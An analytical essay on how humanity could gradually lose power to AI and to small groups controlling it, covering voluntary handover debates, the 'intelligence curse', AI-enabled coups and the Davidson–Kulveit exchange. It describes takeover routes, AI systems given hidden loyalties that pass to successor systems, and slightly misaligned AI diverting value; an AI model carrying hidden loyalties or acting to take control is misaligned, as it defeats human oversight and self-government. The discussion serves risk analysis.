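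### When a loss becomes permanent

People already rely on many systems they neither understand nor supervise. An airline passenger has no influence over how the pilot flies, but she hasn't suffered a serious loss of power. A definition of gradual disempowerment needs a test that distinguishes her situation from a dangerous one.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose such a test, under which humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way to restore it. Delegation, dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough by itself. People don't need to oversee every action, provided they can still challenge important decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates.

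The word "realistic" matters because people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. A parliament might have the legal right to dismiss the AI that collects its taxes, but that right is of little use if the parliament employs nobody who can do the job and would run out of money within a month. A second supplier or a trained reserve staff could make the right usable again.

The test distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it, two things they often confuse. A country under military occupation has little influence but may have a good chance of regaining it. A comfortable population that still makes many decisions could be in a worse position if it is steadily losing the ability to reverse them.

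In practice, people would struggle to tell when a loss of control had become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. People might not learn that they can no longer take back control until they try and fail. A population satisfied with its AI might never try, so it could pass the point of no return without any crisis.

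### Giving power to AI by choice

Handover is the hardest case for this test. If people freely and permanently gave control to an AI that was aligned with the interests of humanity as a whole and governed better than they had, this would be permanent disempowerment by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, even if everyone prospered. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether to call it an existential catastrophe depends partly on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

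Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, thinks that refusing to hand control to AI could itself be a mistake. If an AI could prevent wars and pandemics that human governments would blunder into, keeping humans in charge would lead to more deaths. People often give up control for smaller benefits, as when patients let surgeons operate on them or parliaments let central banks set interest rates.

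The blogger Scott Alexander seems to go further in an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

Ruxandra Teslo objects to this vision. She doesn't see how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule. She also asks when most of humanity would have consented to such a regime, and what democracy would mean once people lived comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Such resignation could lead to the same result as support.

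Teslo's objection about consent is strong, as the examples of the surgeon and the central bank show. A patient chooses an operation for herself, and it ends. A parliament can change a central bank's mandate or abolish the bank. But a permanent handover would bind people who had voted against it and everyone born later, and nobody could reverse it if the AI turned out to be worse than expected. The benefits of a handover might not require it to be permanent, since an AI could govern well under a mandate that people renewed every few years.

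A renewable mandate would pass Sienicki and Sienicki's test only if people remained able to refuse renewal. A well-aligned AI could help by keeping human institutions in working order, even if that were somewhat less efficient. Supporters of a permanent handover might reply that people could then dismiss a good ruler by mistake. The underlying disagreement is about whether self-government is valuable to people only for its results. If it is, the main remaining question is whether anyone could verify that the AI was good enough. If self-government also matters in its own right, people lose something in a handover even when it goes well.

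These questions became a public dispute in late November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, rather than fight to keep control. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is shown to prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should adopt once statistics show they are safer than human drivers.

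Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

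Leaders of rival companies disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

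Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei.

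The reply did not end the argument. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public.

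Amodei's earlier remarks are mostly compatible with his reply if AI that governs people is clearly different from AI that does particular jobs for them. A safer car, for example, doesn't decide where its passengers should live. The theory of gradual disempowerment gives a reason to doubt that the difference will last. A government could keep the final say over every law while AI chose which problems to raise, drafted the bills, predicted their effects and carried them out. An official could have good reasons for delegating any one of these tasks, but together they make up much of the work of governing.

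Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He considers not building superintelligent AI the only better alternative. The others he has seen either involve something worse or would soon fail. He says company leaders speak of doing something democratic in the hope that people, with help from wiser AI systems, will work out the details later.

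## How power could pass to a small group

Only people who already have authority can hand it to AI. In a democracy, the decision to do so would belong to voters and the people they elect. Premise 3 implies that they might no longer be able to make it, because people whom nobody needs lose power to the few who own or command AI.

Power could pass to a small group in two ways. Employers and governments could come to need most people less, and so take less notice of them, without anyone seizing power. Or a few people could use AI to take control of a state.

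### When rulers no longer need people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the fullest account of how power could pass to a small group without anyone seizing it. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can vote against those in power or threaten them. A state that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue, so it builds schools and roads and runs fair courts. A technology company that can't find enough programmers offers them shares and a laundry service.

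If AI takes over the work, money that employers used to pay in wages goes to the owners of AI systems, chips, land and power stations. The government then gets more of its revenue from those owners and less from workers. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose to 80 per cent, nearly all of it from AI companies, worse schools would reduce revenue only a little, but electricity shortages at data centres would reduce it a great deal. Many parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but as Drago and Laine point out, the state would have lost its financial reason to pay for one.

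Rulers also depend on people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an instruction they think is illegal. If drones and software did these jobs, a government could act against the wishes of nearly everyone. Drago and Laine borrow an ancient example from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small class of warriors in chariots could fight with it, and this class dominated everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell. As with the samurai, how widely power was shared depended on how many people the best weapons required, and the best AI weapons might require very few.

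Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, made a similar point about work when she spoke to Qureshi in December 2025. She said that everyone has labour to sell and that nobody can take it away from them. This is too optimistic about the past, because slave owners took it for centuries from people whose work they badly needed. But she is right that most people who are free to withhold their labour have little else to bargain with.

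Wealth would also buy more than it does now. Someone with a huge fortune must now find, persuade and organise capable people to do the work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme Power Concentration*. An owner of AI could instead pay for more computing power and run more copies. Drago and Laine expect this to freeze the social order, since talented people with no money could no longer compete with those who can buy talent directly. They write that even in a rich and comfortable society, people might owe their standing to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

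### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than their wealth would suggest. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large body of research linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. One explanation is that a ruler who gets money from oil or minerals has little reason to educate people so that they can earn more and pay more tax.

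The paper's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion and where about 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is a weak example because the $24 trillion is for minerals still in the ground, which earn no income, and because the country has suffered decades of war.

*From Rents to Welfare*, by Eibl and Hertog, compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

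Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers were generous because they faced subversive movements in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. So Omanis got clinics from a government that didn't need their taxes. For premise 1, this suggests that rulers can have reason to provide for people who aren't useful to them, as long as they fear those people. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last. A ruler who has bought off a revolt can return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts much less frightening. Omanis also gained far more welfare than power, since the sultan kept ruling.

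Norway is the best-known exception. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and is among the richest and happiest countries in the world. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, observes that for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana, and finds this variation more interesting than the poor average performance of resource-rich countries.

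By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining, so the share of revenue that comes from resources does not explain the difference. They put more weight on the fact that Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before anyone found oil there. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

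This is better news for today's democracies than the phrase "intelligence curse" suggests, because they too would have their institutions in place before the money arrived. But Norway's government still has reason to keep its people productive, because about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on workers, and because everyone knows the oil will run out. A government that lived on AI would have neither reason. The oil states are therefore good evidence that rulers with an independent income can neglect their people, but weaker evidence of how often a well-run democracy would.

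### Seizing power with AI

The main study of the other route is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and computer security. The people most likely to attempt a coup using such AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

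Even dictators today depend on other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on the orders and troops to follow them, or at least not to resist. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. But the plotters still had to win over some people and worry about the others, and any of them could reveal the plot. Forethought identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

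- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. For example, a country might rush to buy military robots during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- Somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty. The systems would seem to serve the public while working for one person, as a spy does, and they could pass the loyalty on to the later systems they help to build.
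- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They would then have better advice, and perhaps better weapons, than anybody who might stop them.

AI could also be harder to corrupt than a human army. A soldier may refuse an illegal order, but he may also obey it out of fear, ambition or dislike of the people he is told to shoot. A well-designed system that put the law first would refuse every time. The danger therefore depends less on automation itself than on who decides what the systems obey and whether anyone else can check. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and that they let outsiders look for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, so that no single person directs enough machines to take over. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing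 power.

There is less evidence for this route than for the first. Researchers can study dozens of oil states, but nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Researchers have built AI systems that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, which shows that a hidden loyalty is technically possible. It is still unknown whether such a loyalty could survive serious testing before an army used the system.

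### How the two routes help each other

In *Extreme Power Concentration*, Hadshar adds a third danger: people will find it harder to understand what is happening. She thinks a power grab or economic loss might be enough on its own to lead to extreme concentration. Confusion alone probably wouldn't be, in her view, but it could contribute. She is especially worried about the three in combination. Someone who controls a government can enrich their allies and censor the news. A very rich company can buy political influence, which makes a later power grab easier. People who don't know what is going on can't organise against either.

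She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 it builds AI that can do AI research as well as people. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI work under a secret council on which Apex has three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of most of the country's computing power for AI, but drops the idea when the council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict economic collapse if the merger fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the leaders of Apex and the company it merged with could take over openly, but they don't need to.

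A small group could gain power even while elections continue. Hadshar told Qureshi that she doesn't expect countries like the United States to take the vote away. She imagines parties picking their candidates with the help of biased AI, and the candidates then competing by offering handouts because nobody has a job. "The candidate who offers people the nicest material sops wins," she said in the transcript that 80,000 Hours published. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Voters might be content because they would be getting richer, but they would have lost their say over nearly everything except the size of the handouts.

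Confusion is the least studied of the three. Qureshi asked why people wouldn't simply distrust what an AI said about the powerful. Hadshar agreed that if AI advice were blatantly bad, people might stop using it and so avoid the worst. She worries more about a slight bias in systems that are otherwise very useful. The public as a whole may matter less here than journalists and judges, who might have to rely on AI because events were moving too fast to follow without it. This seems plausible, but it is the easiest part of the argument to overstate. People have always had biased newspapers and advisers, and rivals have usually been eager to expose them. If another company or country had its own AI, that AI could expose bias too.

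### Who loses out first

People are unlikely to become unnecessary all at once. The order matters because each group that loses its work also loses some of its ability to help the next group.

Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the analyst costs. At first, most companies dismiss nobody but hire fewer graduates. As the systems improve, the companies lay off junior staff during the next downturn, then managers, and finally most executives. A few may end up with no human employees, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step. They expect regulation, unions and cautious bosses to slow the process, and they think manual workers will keep their jobs for longer because robots lag behind.

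Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, thinks this order is dangerous for governments. He argues that poor and angry people rarely make a revolution by themselves. They need leaders and organisation, which usually come from people who trained for the elite and failed to get in. He calls these people counter-elites, and thinks a surplus of educated young people has been the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring. The wages of American men without degrees have stagnated since the late 1970s, but without such leaders these men have been able to do little more than vote for populists.

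Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of their reported starting salaries are near $190,000 and about half are near $60,000, and many in the lower group have large student debts. In 2023 he cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, and Turchin thought that if AI left many more lawyers without prospects, some would turn against the system, which in the past had usually led to revolution, civil war or both.

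If Turchin is right, it helps that AI affects graduates' jobs early, when they would still have many allies whose work was needed. A small group could not then count on taking power without resistance. But a revolution led by disappointed professionals need not spread power. Lenin and Castro, both Turchin's examples, each set up one-party rule. A successful revolt against the owners of AI might likewise only replace them with new owners.

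The displaced would also need support from people who still have jobs. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a mathematical model to explain why they might not get it. One side wants to stop AI from replacing people, and the other wants to let it. The first side consists of *m* separate groups, such as artists, actors and drivers, and the second of *n*. The second side is *s* times as strong in total, and each side divides its strength equally among its groups. They fight a series of battles, one group against one group, and the chance that the first side wins a battle is

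p = 1/(1 + s·m/n)

The first side loses the whole conflict once it has lost *m* more battles than it has won, and it wins once it has won *n* more than it has lost. Its overall chance of success is then

q = (1 − (s·m/n)^m)/(1 − (s·m/n)^(m+n))

except when s·m/n is exactly 1, when it is m/(m+n). With ten groups on the other side, the formula gives these results:

| Groups resisting AI replacement | Chance of success if the other side is half as strong | Chance if it is five times as strong |
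|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

Staying separate helps a movement a little against a weak opponent, because a single defeat doesn't end the whole movement, but it ruins its chances against a strong one. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity always gives the best chance when the opponent's strength, *s*, is large enough.

They then ask whether people would choose to unite. Each member has to pay a cost *c* at once, and every member has to agree, so one refusal prevents the alliance. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit *b* every year from then on, but values later years less, at a discount rate *r*. A member agrees only if

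(q_united − q_divided)·b/(e^r − 1) > c

Suppose two groups could merge against the stronger opponent described above, and that this would raise their chance of success from 17 to 50 per cent. Suppose also that winning is worth $1,000 a year to each member. A member who values next year's benefit at 95 per cent of this year's would pay up to about $6,500 to unite, while one who values it at 61 per cent would pay only up to about $510.

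In the model, people may wait and see for five reasons: they are impatient, they underestimate how much they stand to lose, they expect to gain from being replaced, they think defeat is certain whatever they do, or they think victory is. The last two are opposite mistakes, but both make joining the resistance seem pointless. A campaign that exaggerated the power of AI companies could therefore weaken resistance as much as one that understated it.

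Park and Tegmark illustrate this with digital artists. In 2022, AI image generators alarmed some of them, while others thought the threat was overblown. Within a year the images were far better and many artists had lost income. Park and Tegmark also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity that packaging companies set up, whose advertisements distracted environmentalists from how much packaging there should be. These cases fit the model, but they don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

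The model makes unity harder than it usually is by requiring everyone to agree, since real alliances can form without every possible member. It also makes unity too easy in another way, because nobody in the model can benefit from an alliance they refused to support. In reality, a lawyer can leave the campaigning to artists and still gain if they win. The most important assumption is that the opponent is strong. If AI companies are weaker than they look, a divided movement might still do well.

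Drago and Laine's order of replacement makes the problem worse inside a single profession. A senior partner in a law firm profits when AI replaces the junior lawyers, and she may be close to retirement, so her *b* in the model is low or even negative. Yet she is the person politicians and judges are most likely to listen to.

### Whether free models would spread power

Cowen's doubt that only a few people will own AI has become a common objection to premise 3. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. In late 2026 the best of these were only some months behind the best closed ones. If nearly everyone can have nearly the best AI, it is hard to see how a small group could use it to dominate everyone else.

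This is a good reply to the fear of exclusive access, because a would-be dictator is in a much weaker position if journalists, rival companies and foreign governments have systems almost as good. But a lag of a few months, which matters little while AI improves at an ordinary pace, would matter much more if the leading company used AI to speed up its own research. That company could also keep its best systems private.

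Anyone with a copy of the model also needs computers to run it. One person with a good computer might run a single assistant, while a company with several data centres runs millions of copies of the same model day and night. A handful of companies make the advanced chips and own most of the large data centres, so a few companies would still control most of the hardware even if the software were free.

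Free models offer the least protection when power passes to a small group without anyone seizing it, and they may even speed that process up. If an open model can do an accountant's job, she can download it, but so can all of her clients, who then no longer need to pay her. Having the model does not give her anything else to sell. Drago and Laine do want AI to spread widely, but giving away a system that replaces its users would not achieve what they want. They would like developers to build tools that make people more productive and, later, AI that serves each user's own interests.

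### Whether the losers would resist

Nearly everyone would lose if a tiny group came to rule, including most of today's elite, such as generals, senators, the heads of rival companies and anyone whose fortune is unrelated to AI. These people are well informed and have a lot of power to defend. *Extreme Power Concentration* calls this a reason for hope, and Forethought adds that even the most powerful leaders should want strong protections as long as none of them can be sure of ending up in charge.

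Hadshar replies that powerful people might not notice in time, or might be unable to agree on what to do. Courts and parliaments work at human speed and took centuries to develop. Each powerful person might also hope to join the winning group, and some might try to seize power themselves because they feared a rival was about to. She told Qureshi that the prospect of a terrible outcome has not usually made powerful people behave sensibly.

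The objection works better against a coup than against a slow loss of influence. A coup is a single event that everyone can oppose at once, and the plotters may go to prison if it fails. A slow loss of influence has no such moment. A general who would fight a coup may still sign a contract for drones that need no soldiers, because the drones are better and the other side is buying them. He may retire before he realizes that the drones have replaced everyone under his command who could refuse an order.

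### Whether democracies could tax and share the gains

The simplest objection is that a democracy could tax AI companies and give everyone a good income. People would lose their jobs but keep a share of the wealth, because they could still vote for it.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would do this on a large enough scale. Many are already heavily in debt, and growth might not be fast enough to pay for a generous basic income until there are capable robots, by which time many office workers would already have lost their jobs. A country that taxed AI heavily could also fall behind one that didn't. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions in inequality have always followed total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. If so, no society has ever greatly reduced inequality by choice alone. However, a country would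 not need to make incomes equal to keep everyone comfortable, and rich countries already spend far more on welfare than a century ago.

Most of the leading AI companies are also in a few countries, and only those countries could easily tax them. Drago and Laine find it hard to imagine even the United States paying a basic income to foreigners. If a call-centre worker in Manila lost her job to an American AI system, the politicians she could vote for would not have the power to tax the system's owner.

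Even a generous payment would replace people's lost income but not their influence. Norway's oil fund is therefore a better model than a handout. Norwegians own the fund through a state that they control, and they built that state before the oil money came. A democracy that wanted to do the same with AI would be wise to settle who owns what while its citizens can still strike and its soldiers can still refuse orders. If it waited, it would be bargaining with the companies that paid for most of its budget.

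## Whether the small group would lose power too

If a democracy waited too long, its citizens would have to bargain with the few people who owned or commanded AI. Premise 4 implies that those few would in turn lose their power to AI, because they would come to depend on it.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, accepts something close to premise 3 but doubts premise 4. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is a set of rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In it he says he doesn't see how the owners, executives and officials who ended up with power would then lose it, unless the AI was misaligned. Kulveit and some of his colleagues replied.

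### Why the owners might stay in charge

Davidson starts by arguing that if people stop earning wages, somebody else must receive the income. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), capital's share likewise approaches 100 per cent if AI eventually performs every essential task on its own. Capital belongs to people, so humans as a group would still receive all the income, although far fewer of them would share it. These owners would not need to be good at investing, because superhuman AI could manage their money.

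Companies might also pay wages to AI systems. Davidson thinks competition would push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, because if an AI worker earned more than that, somebody could profit by starting another copy. The systems would then have nothing left to save, so they could not become rich. If they did earn more, governments could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

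One of Kulveit's colleagues objected that, by the same reasoning, no company could ever grow, because competition should push its revenue down to its costs. Yet some companies do earn a surplus, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage from their size. He added that monkeys could have wrongly concluded they were safe because humans tend to multiply until they live at subsistence. Davidson replied that no part of the human economy exists to serve monkeys, whereas an AI economy would start out serving people. But he conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit.

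The concession matters because a small share can grow. Suppose AI systems came to own 1 per cent of all wealth, people owned the rest, and both earned 10 per cent a year. If AI reinvested all its returns and people spent half of theirs, AI wealth would grow by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 5 per cent. AI would then own half of everything after about 99 years. Davidson's case therefore holds only if AI owns nothing or governments keep taxing what it owns.

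Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to give AI property, and this is one of his best points. Competition rewards owners for delegating decisions to AI, but an owner can let her AI trade, hire and build without asking her permission and still keep the profits. A rival who signed the profits over to his AI would not move any faster, so he would gain no advantage.

Property could still gradually pass to AI for other reasons. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that cannot own assets. It imagines a father, Brad, who leaves money to keep his AI companion running after his death so that it can care for his son, which current law probably allows. Brad might also want the AI to manage his intellectual property or run a nonprofit he founded, and it would then be using its own economic judgement.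 The essay warns that, in practice, managing property can quickly become hard to distinguish from owning it. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the Kulveit paper, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks it would be very unstable for the most productive beings in an economy to remain without legal standing forever. That is a prediction about politics, though, and competition between owners doesn't show that it is right.

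Davidson's next argument is about numbers. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. Why would they compete so fiercely that all of them lost control? They would meet again and again, which makes it easier to keep a bargain. Suppose two leaders each decide every year whether to race ahead with risky AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, that leader gains 5 and the other gets nothing. A leader who breaks the bargain gains 5 once and then 1 a year, because the other starts racing too. If *d* is how much a leader values next year's gains compared with this year's, holding back is at least as good when

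3/(1−d) ≥ 5 + d/(1−d)

which means that *d* must be at least one half. Most people are more patient than that. But the calculation assumes that there is always another round and that each leader can see what the other is doing. If a single year of racing brought a permanent lead, worth 5 every year, no amount of patience would make holding back worthwhile.

Finally, leaders who had solved alignment could have truthful superintelligent advisers. Davidson finds it hard to picture how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would then lose power, since their advisers would warn them. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems fought a fierce economic or military contest, then come out and control whatever those systems had won.

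Davidson grants that everyone could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A tenth of a large risk may still be large. If extreme concentration had a 20 per cent chance, a permanent loss of power by all of humanity would have a 2 per cent chance. One of the paper's authors objected that the danger only had to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson then qualified his summary.

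Davidson's argument is bleak for everybody outside the small group. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that owners will lobby against any basic income that rises in step with their profits. A basic income that began at 30 per cent of national income and grew by 2 per cent a year, while the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, would be less than 7 per cent of national income after twenty years.

### Property, the Crown and the wishes of the rich

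Kulveit first replies that owners keep their property only as long as a state protects it. In a later essay, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a government or a company. Davidson asked why this would matter more than today. A colleague answered for Kulveit that someone who loses her savings but can still work doesn't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position if nobody earned wages.

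That is a good reason for shareholders to worry, but rulers have less to fear, because they control the state that protects or takes the property. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and controlled its largest oil company. The police arrested him that October, and the state then broke up the company. His ownership did little to protect him from Vladimir Putin, who gained power as a result. If AI made such seizures easier, the small group would get smaller, but humans would still be in charge.

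Kulveit's second reply also applies to rulers. The British state does much of its work in the king's name. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a good deal of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Now he has practically no say, though they are still collected in his name. Kulveit thinks people could end up in the same position, with AI collecting an income in their names while they have very little say in how it does so or where the money goes.

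One commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted limits. The American colonies left by revolution, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Only after this, on the commenter's account, did British kings give up the rest of their power when Parliament asked. The equivalent would be AI systems conquering some countries by force, after which the others surrendered without a fight, which looks much more like AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

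The commenter is right that the monarchy's loss of power began with revolt, which settled who would win a fight. But the king who replaced James II still chose his own ministers and ran foreign policy, and later monarchs lost most of their remaining powers over the next two centuries without a battle. George III gave up the income from the Crown lands in return for a fixed yearly payment in 1760, sixteen years before the American colonies declared independence. No monarch has refused to sign an act of Parliament since 1708, although no law forbids it.

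Even so, the kings lost their power to people who wanted it and had shown they could take it. If AI systems do what their owners want, they are not in Parliament's position. For the analogy to hold, something else must then gain power as the ruler loses it. Kulveit suggests culture and the institutions that rulers are supposed to run.

Davidson had argued that rich people would control culture through what they bought. AI might write all the films and songs, but humans would be the paying customers. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers want. His example was political talk on Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts on the American right and live on the payments for their posts. He said they influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that ideas that were bad for Musk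 had generally reduced his power, and that humans would own the AI that produced culture. Human ownership did not reassure the colleague who had answered for Kulveit about savings and pensions, since the owners might be shareholders in a company that made its money from clickbait.

In the later essay, Kulveit compares people to a five-year-old. Parents can change what the child wants, often just by pointing out consequences or taking her somewhere new. AI far more capable than adults might change what adults want in the same way. If an AI did this to its owner, she would still get everything she asked for.

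The French court offers a milder precedent. Its members read Voltaire, whose opinions threatened them, because he was funnier than anybody on their side. The commenter who raised the bloodshed thought that something similar had helped to persuade kings to give up power, and that AI writers might persuade humans to do so. But he added that wit was scarce in the eighteenth century, and AI could make it plentiful. Even if 99 per cent of AI writers favoured AI rule, the 1 per cent who favoured people might be about as entertaining, and readers could then choose the side they found more appealing. That seems right if people are free to choose what they read, but it would not help much if one company supplied nearly all their reading.

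### Whom a government's AI would serve

Kulveit also disputes that a few dozen people control the leading states and companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. A chief executive who refused to automate because she liked having human colleagues would soon face pressure from her board, which would itself face pressure from investors.

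He therefore asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. It might serve the American state in general. The president and Congress could then merely rubber-stamp what the state's systems have worked out, and no human would have real power. Or it might serve particular people, such as the president. This would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both the state and its citizens would fight it.

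Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. It might well do so, but a state can protect its people without letting any of them decide anything, as a hospital does with patients in a coma. The second question is a fair one about welfare, but answering it doesn't settle who has power.

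The first question is harder for Kulveit. His choice between the state and the president also leaves out the possibility that AI could obey the law while elected legislators kept the power to change it. The president would then have no personal command over AI, and the country would still be a republic. Human rule would depend on whether legislators could write a law without AI drafting it, and whether passing that law changed anything.

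*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they might lose that ability. Institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People who no longer make decisions get worse at making them, and eventually they can't challenge the AI systems, even though they still have their votes and offices. Each step is plausible, but the paper only asserts that the loss is permanent. A legislature that saw its skills fading could decide to practise them, as airline pilots do when they fly by hand.

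Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument holds if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He says it would fail under a much more ambitious definition, such as AI doing what humanity would want if it had thought everything through. Davidson replied that even under Kulveit's weaker definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

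### Many rivals and machines that flatter

Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, spread across the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' systems for particular customers. In this scenario, the AI doesn't seek power, but it is somewhat misaligned. It spends some of what it earns on things of no value to anyone, though firms that use it still outcompete firms that don't.

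People find reasons to accept this. Some say nobody is in a position to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away, or adopt successionism, the belief that AI ought to take humanity's place. In the end, an owner can compete only by using systems that return less than 1 per cent of the value they create and keep the rest for their own ends. A shrinking minority of sensible investors keeps some control.

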